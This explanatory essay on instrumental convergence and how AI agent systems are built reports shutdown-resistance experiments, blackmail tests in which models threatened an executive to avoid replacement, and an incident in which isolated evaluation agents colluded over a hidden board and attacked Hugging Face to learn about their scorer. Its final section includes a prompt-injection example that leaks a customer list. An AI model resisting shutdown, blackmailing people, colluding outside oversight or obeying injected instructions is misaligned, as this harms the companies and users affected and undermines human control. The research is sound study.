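Whether the agent resists shutdown also depends on what else it cares about. If stopping on request counts as part of doing the task well, the same reasoning favours stopping. Turner and colleagues warn that designers may find it hard to specify rewards that avoid bad forms of power-seeking, but their theorem doesn't settle how difficult this is in training.

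Thorstad's objection has less force against this modest version. An agent that disables one off switch to finish one task does something its operators would want to prevent, even if it isn't trying to rule the world. The further claim that such behaviour would lead to the disempowerment of humanity needs separate support. In his 2025 paper, Tarsney argued that the claim about power contains some truth but may not help us predict much unless we know the agent's final goals. He thought it was more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

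### Three explanations for a model's behaviour

Tests can show whether real models behave this way, but the behaviour has several possible explanations. A model that avoids shutdown may be choosing its action for the outcome. It may instead be writing a plausible continuation, since its training text includes many stories about machines that resist being turned off. Or it may be repeating a habit that reinforcement learning has strengthened, such as getting around whatever interrupts a task.

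Researchers can partly separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the model acts for a result, its behaviour should change when the consequences change. If it is continuing a story, dramatic details should have a large effect. If it is acting from habit, the behaviour should appear mainly in situations that resemble training, even when it achieves nothing useful.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

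In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models simple mathematics problems on a test computer. Partway through, the models received a notice that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. The researchers counted how often the models interfered with the shutdown to carry on.

In an early set of 100 runs per model, researchers told the models to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's codex-mini interfered in 12 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, while the models from Anthropic, Google and xAI always complied. Without that instruction, o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs.

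Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. The model had to finish the problems and allow a shutdown that would prevent this, and nobody had told it which mattered more. When they added a statement that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini stopped resisting altogether.

Palisade then did more than 100,000 runs on 13 models, with different wordings. Some models still interfered with shutdown when the instructions clearly told them not to, in one case 97 per cent of the time. The rate changed with how clear and emphatic the instructions were, and it rose when a model was told that it would never run again. Oddly, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their standing instructions.

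Ambiguity in the instructions explains much of the early result, but not all of the later ones. A wish to survive probably doesn't explain most of the resistance to shutdown, because clearer wording would be unlikely to remove such a wish. The results fit both a model that is trying to finish its task and one that has learned to clear obstacles, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming rewards both. The effect of "never run again" could come from imitating fiction or from some concern with survival. A useful next test would be to tell the model that another copy will complete the remaining problems. A model whose only goal was to get them solved should then allow the shutdown, while one with a habit of clearing obstacles might not.

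### Anthropic's blackmail scenarios

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model acted as an email agent at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. The researchers measured how often the model threatened to expose the affair.

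| Model | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

In these runs, the model faced replacement and its assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new direction. When Anthropic varied these two conditions, either alone could lead to blackmail, but the models behaved properly when neither was present. So the blackmail depended on what the model stood to lose, not just on its finding a secret.

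In one variation, some models resorted to blackmail even though the emails stated that their replacement would pursue the same goal. The simplest account of instrumental convergence does not easily explain this, because an agent that cared only about that goal would have had little reason to object to being replaced, unless it doubted the emails. These models may have valued their own continuation, or they may have recognised a familiar story and acted it out.

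The scenario certainly resembled one. The researchers put the affair, the deadline and the executive's role close together and left the model few ways to respond other than blackmail. In terms of the engineering objection, they solved the search problem for the model by making blackmail an obvious option. Anthropic acknowledged that the setting was artificial and reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use, so the percentages don't estimate how often a deployed agent would do this.

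Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, published a wider criticism that year. They compared research on AI scheming to 1970s studies that claimed to have taught apes language, in which researchers relied on anecdotes and read human motives into ambiguous behaviour. Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence than an anecdote because it compared conditions, but that comparison alone is not enough to establish a motive.

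The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 7 per cent of those in which it said it was a test. If the model had been playing a part in an obvious story, we might expect more blackmail when it said the situation was a test. But it may also have learned to behave well in tests. That would resemble the late snapshot of o3, which kept its promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

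### The Hugging Face incident

In the most serious case so far, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cyber evaluation rather than a test of shutdown or blackmail. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly seeking information about the scorer, not the answers.

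This behaviour is much closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted than a model keeping itself running for a few more mathematics problems. The agents went well outside their task, and acted against a real company, to get information about a scorer. That information is an instrumental resource, because it is useful only for what an agent can do with it later. METR's conclusion doesn't require the agents to be maximisers or to desire power in general. Agents that were trying to get a good score, and could find a way to learn more about the scoring, would have had enough reason to act this way.

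Habit is also a plausible part of the explanation. Højmark and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a model increasingly attentive to what its grader rewards. If training had a similar effect on these agents, they might have looked for a scorer out of habit, whether or not knowing about it would raise their score. Imitation may also have played a part, because a model in a cyber evaluation has to act as an attacker, and its training text contains many descriptions of attacks.

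The number of participants is hard to interpret because the agents shared a message board. Once one agent had posted a plan, it became part of the text that other agents read and continued from, so the 700 participants didn't make 700 independent decisions. The board also let one agent's aim pass to others, which the experiments on error-incoherence had not included. Agents whose separate attempts would have varied a great deal could then work towards the same result.

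About 500 agents did not join. If they had read the same plans and judged that the attack wouldn't help their score, that would favour the explanation based on outcomes. If most of them had never seen the messages, the spread of text between agents would explain more.

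## Services, tools and agents: how whole systems are put together

A commercial AI product usually consists of one or more trained models, ordinary software that connects them, and people who approve some of the steps. The whole product may behave quite differently from any model inside it. A second form of the engineering objection is therefore that a single agent with a utility function is a poor model of a system people assemble from parts.

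### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) made the fullest case for this view in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that AI can take over the tasks involved in AI research and development one at a time, including writing training algorithms, building tests and designing chips. Progress could therefore become very fast without any single system that rewrites itself. Drexler expects this process to produce a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with bounded resources for a client, which may be a person or another program. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can become as general as its users want even if no part of it is.

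Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need a great deal of knowledge about history, psychology and chemistry, but its job is to turn one text into another and then stop. If developers made it better and cheaper, they would remove any computing used for other things. Drexler argues that stronger optimisation therefore makes a system with a bounded task less dangerous, contrary to a common assumption, because it removes wasted effort such as planning for next year.

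He thinks researchers expect AI systems to be agents because they have taken people as their model. Expected utility theory began as an idealised account of human decisions. Researchers who apply it to machines leave out human values and limitations but keep the idea of a mind that guides one individual through life. Software, unlike an animal, need not exist continuously, learn from its own experience or protect itself. A developer can collect data from a million cars, train one new driving program, and install it in all of them as a program that no longer learns.

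Drexler also denies that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that a collection of services is a single maximiser. A program that makes only one choice can't be inconsistent, so it satisfies the axioms trivially. And a group can be inconsistent even if all its members are consistent. For example, if three services each rank designs X, Y and Z consistently and the majority decides, the group can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

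| Reviewer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | X | Y | Z |
| Cost | Y | Z | X |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three reviewers prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The group's preferences are circular, so no utility function fits them, even though each reviewer's own ranking is consistent. A committee with circular preferences can still approve a dangerous design.

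Drexler sees the main safety advantage as developers' ability to check parts separately. They can test each service, limit what information it receives, compare several proposals, and have one service look for faults in another's work. These checks depend on the services making different mistakes. If each reviewer misses a tenth of all faults, three reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would together miss one fault in 1,000. But if the three are copies of the same model, and half of the faults that one copy misses are faults no copy can detect, they would together miss about one in 20.

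Drexler sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects someone to build a self-improving agent unless others actively prevent it. Powerful services would make this easier. He hopes that by then people will have services strong enough to defend them.

### A tool that reports and an agent that acts

Holden Karnofsky had made a simpler proposal in 2012, in a criticism of MIRI that *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces. He compared two programs, an agent and a tool, that both use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives, as Google Maps displays a route.

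The short program Karnofsky had sent to Tallinn was a tool of this kind, and replacing its last line would turn it into an agent. He thought this line made a great difference to safety. A tool may misunderstand the question and recommend the wrong action, but it has no reason to deceive anyone, because nothing in its instructions tells it to get the action carried out. He distinguished a tool from an "oracle" for the same reason, since he understood an oracle as an agent with its own goals that people keep confined and question.

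Yudkowsky replied that nearly all the difficult work comes before the last line. A planner that only reports still needs to understand what the user wants, predict the effects of each plan, and find a good plan among all the possible ones. It also has to explain its choice. The full reason for one of Deep Blue's moves was a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, no doctor could tell by reading it whether the resulting protein would work. The designers would therefore need a rule for choosing good explanations, and that rule is another objective they could get wrong.

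Drexler's report contains a partial answer, which is to score advice by what would happen if the user took it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a treatment is worth 10 to a patient who accepts it and 0 to one who refuses.

| Description of the treatment | Chance that the patient accepts | Score for what happens | Score for what would happen if the patient accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50% | 5 | 10 |
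| Leaves out the side effects | 90% | 9 | 10 |

An adviser trained on the first score learns to leave out the side effects. The second score removes this incentive but doesn't reward honesty, so developers would have to score accuracy separately. Drexler also warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons. If a company keeps whichever adviser its customers like best, the incentive to persuade returns, even though no adviser was designed to have it.

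A tool that plans well might also recommend that the user make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes good use of everything the user controls, and the AI is one of the most useful of those things. A tool asked how to run a warehouse could honestly answer that the user should let it run the warehouse. The user can still refuse, so Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents still holds, but it then depends on users turning down help that would work.

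### Why agents may outcompete tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern, argues that users mostly won't refuse agents. People who ask for directions, for example, do so because they want to reach their destination. Requiring human approval also limits speed. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human decision can therefore become at most twice as fast. Approval may not reduce errors either. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, the person's judgement once helped a great deal. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of mistakes by the human partner.

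His more original argument is that choosing actions also makes a system better at learning and reasoning. For example, if one of a program's last 1,024 versions introduced a fault that every later version contains, an agent can find that version in 10 tests by starting in the middle and using each result to halve the possibilities. A tool that has to list all its tests in advance needs 1,023. A system can similarly gain by choosing which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and which experiment to run next.

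Gwern adds that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and then does as well as a tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Without that data, a tool that gives bad advice about a database may do much less damage than an agent that deletes it.

Gwern uses "action" very broadly. He includes a neural network giving more weight to some words of its input than to others, which doesn't let the network influence the world. The agent looking for the faulty version of a program needs permission to run tests on a copy, but not to send email or spend money. Gwern therefore makes a strong case that systems that can act will outperform systems that can't, but a weaker case that the most capable systems need wide powers.

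In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that they expect training to push a model towards steering by results even if a company sells it as a tool. They also say companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

### Whether tasks come apart

Drexler's position depends on people being able to divide large tasks into bounded ones. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, thought this would often fail. To write his own essay, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas and revise it as he wrote. He didn't see how one service could hold that impression while another did the writing. Parts that learn to communicate in their own way would probably outperform parts whose roles and messages people can understand. But if nobody knows what each part does, calling the parts services gives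 little reassurance, since we could also call each lobe of the brain a service.

Someone or something also has to decide which services to use. Ngo worried about an overseer that combines them to carry out arbitrary tasks, because it would need broad knowledge and might have to follow a plan for months. If it had a goal of its own, it would use the bounded services to pursue that goal. He also expected companies to remove people from decision-making. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on the AI's advice, a company has little reason to keep paying one, and it may give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, but he expects people to keep control of strategic decisions, where the stakes are high and a delay does less harm than in a battle or a market.

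Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, found Drexler's picture sensible. He compared it to the way people built cars, cranes and guns as separate machines, although one human body can run, lift and fight. But he doubted that services could handle problems with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, without something like common sense. Drexler thinks a service could have this general knowledge without being an agent. Alexander wasn't sure, and asked whether agents might be easier to train. Even if services came first, he expected pressure to build agents eventually, because they would be more effective.

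### What language models changed

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. When Drexler reviewed the report in 2023, he thought its general account of AI development still fitted quite well, but he had not anticipated anything like language models. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services. Instead, one general model could translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions, and developers adapted it to a particular job with further training or just a prompt. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier.

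Language models also weakened two of his arguments. He had claimed that combining many abilities in one agent would be needlessly complicated, but training had combined them in one model. He had also expected little demand for general agents, but by 2023 he thought they might be easier to build than he had supposed and that people would probably build them. He also worried that a model without goals of its own could play a character with very bad ones.

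A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* went further and argued that AI was moving towards one huge unified system rather than the millions of separate ones Drexler had predicted. That is a fair description of the trained model but not of how people use it. A company may run the same weights in thousands of sessions, each with its own instructions, data and permissions. Even sessions with different jobs can share the model's blind spots, which makes them less useful for checking each other.

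### How current agent products work

In a guide published in December 2024, Anthropic distinguished workflows, where a programmer fixes the order of the steps, from agents, where the model decides what to do next. A coding agent works roughly like this:

1. The software gives the model the user's request, standing instructions from the developer, and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command.
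2. The model writes a tool call, or a final answer.
3. The software checks the call against its permission rules. It may allow the call, block it, or ask the user.
4. If the call goes ahead, the software runs it and adds the result to the text that the model sees.
5. The loop returns to step 2 until the model gives its answer, the user interrupts, or the run reaches a limit on steps or spending.

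Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents is now mostly a setting in step 3, so the same model can be close to a tool for one user and an agent for another. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks before it edits files or runs commands that change anything. Users can approve certain commands in advance, forbid others, or turn the questions off. OpenAI's documentation for its Codex agent describes two separate settings. A sandbox determines which files and networks the agent's commands can reach, and an approval policy determines when the agent must ask to go beyond those limits.

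Many products also have subagents. In Claude Code, a subagent has its own instructions, list of permitted tools and working text, and it returns a result to the main agent. For example, a user can create a subagent that reviews code but can't change it. A subagent is very similar to a Drexler service, except that it usually runs on a general model and the main agent decides when to use it. The main agent is the overseer that Ngo described.

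Anthropic's experience with a research product, described in June 2025, supports both men. A lead agent plans the research, assigns topics to subagents that search in parallel, and decides whether their findings are enough. On Anthropic's own test, this system did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent. But it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a separate browsing test, token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from extra computing rather than dividing the work. When the lead agent's instructions were vague, subagents duplicated each other's searches. Anthropic also thought most programming tasks had fewer parts that agents could work on separately than research did.

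Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave an example of the difficulty in the same month. If one subagent builds the background for a simple game about a flying bird and another builds the bird, the background may look like it belongs to a different game and the bird may not move properly in it, even though each subagent did its own task reasonably. Cognition recommended a single agent that can see the whole history of the work, which is close to Ngo's point about writing an essay.

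The tasks that agents can complete have become much longer. METR estimated a time horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 are uncertain, but the lowest is 11.3 hours. Users leave agents alone for much shorter periods. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds without interruption. The longest one in 1,000 stretches lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier.

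The same study found that new users approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Gwern and Ngo predicted this trend. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent, so they seem to have changed how they supervise it rather than stopped supervising it. Anthropic estimated that, across agents using its models through its public interface, 73 per cent of tool calls had some human involvement and 0.8 per cent, or one in 125, were irreversible.

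Developers have partly replaced human approval with limits on what an agent can access. Anthropic said in October 2025 that a sandbox had reduced permission requests in its own use of Claude Code by 84 per cent. An agent inside a sandbox can act quickly without a person approving each command, which answers Gwern's point about speed for tasks whose files and tools fit inside. A sandbox doesn't help with tasks such as negotiating a contract, where the agent has to affect people outside it.

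### One agent, many agents or neither

A group of bounded agents can be treated as one agent if it still reaches the same result when something gets in its way. An engineer can test this by removing a part or blocking a route. If a subagent in a research system fails, the lead agent can start another and get the same report written. Until the report is finished, it makes sense to treat the system as one agent whose goal comes from the lead agent's instructions.

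Two purchasing agents that bargain for different companies are better treated as separate agents, because each tries to get a result that the other resists. A fixed process that translates a document, checks the names and lays out the pages may be neither one agent nor several. If the translator fails, nothing in the process looks for another way to get the document translated, so a flowchart is more useful than a utility function for predicting what happens.

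A system can also steer towards a result that none of its parts represents. Suppose a website uses one service to write two versions of a headline each day, another to count clicks, and a third to keep the winner as the starting point for the next day's versions. Every job ends within a day. Over several months the loop may still arrive at very misleading headlines, because it keeps selecting for clicks, and testing each service separately would miss this. As with repeated quantilising, the effects of the choices multiply. Each daily choice can make an outcome up to twice as likely, so 30 days of choices can make it up to about a billion times as likely.

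An engineer who treats the system as one agent checks what the complete loop rewards, whether it stops when the task is done, and what it does when the task is impossible. The engineer also checks saved notes, because they can carry an aim from one bounded session to the next. An engineer who treats the system as a set of parts asks what each part can read and change, how long it runs, and where its output goes.

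Those questions must also cover the connections between components. Suppose one agent reads incoming email and a private customer database but can't send anything outside the company. A second agent publishes web pages but can't open the database, and the two share a folder of notes. A stranger emails an instruction to copy the customer list into the notes, the first agent obeys, and the second publishes it. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions or needed a harmful goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also shared information through a route that wasn't supposed to exist, so an engineer has to test which connections work in practice as well as read the design. In the email example, the engineer could prevent the leak by giving the two agents separate folders, without settling whether the pair counts as one agent.
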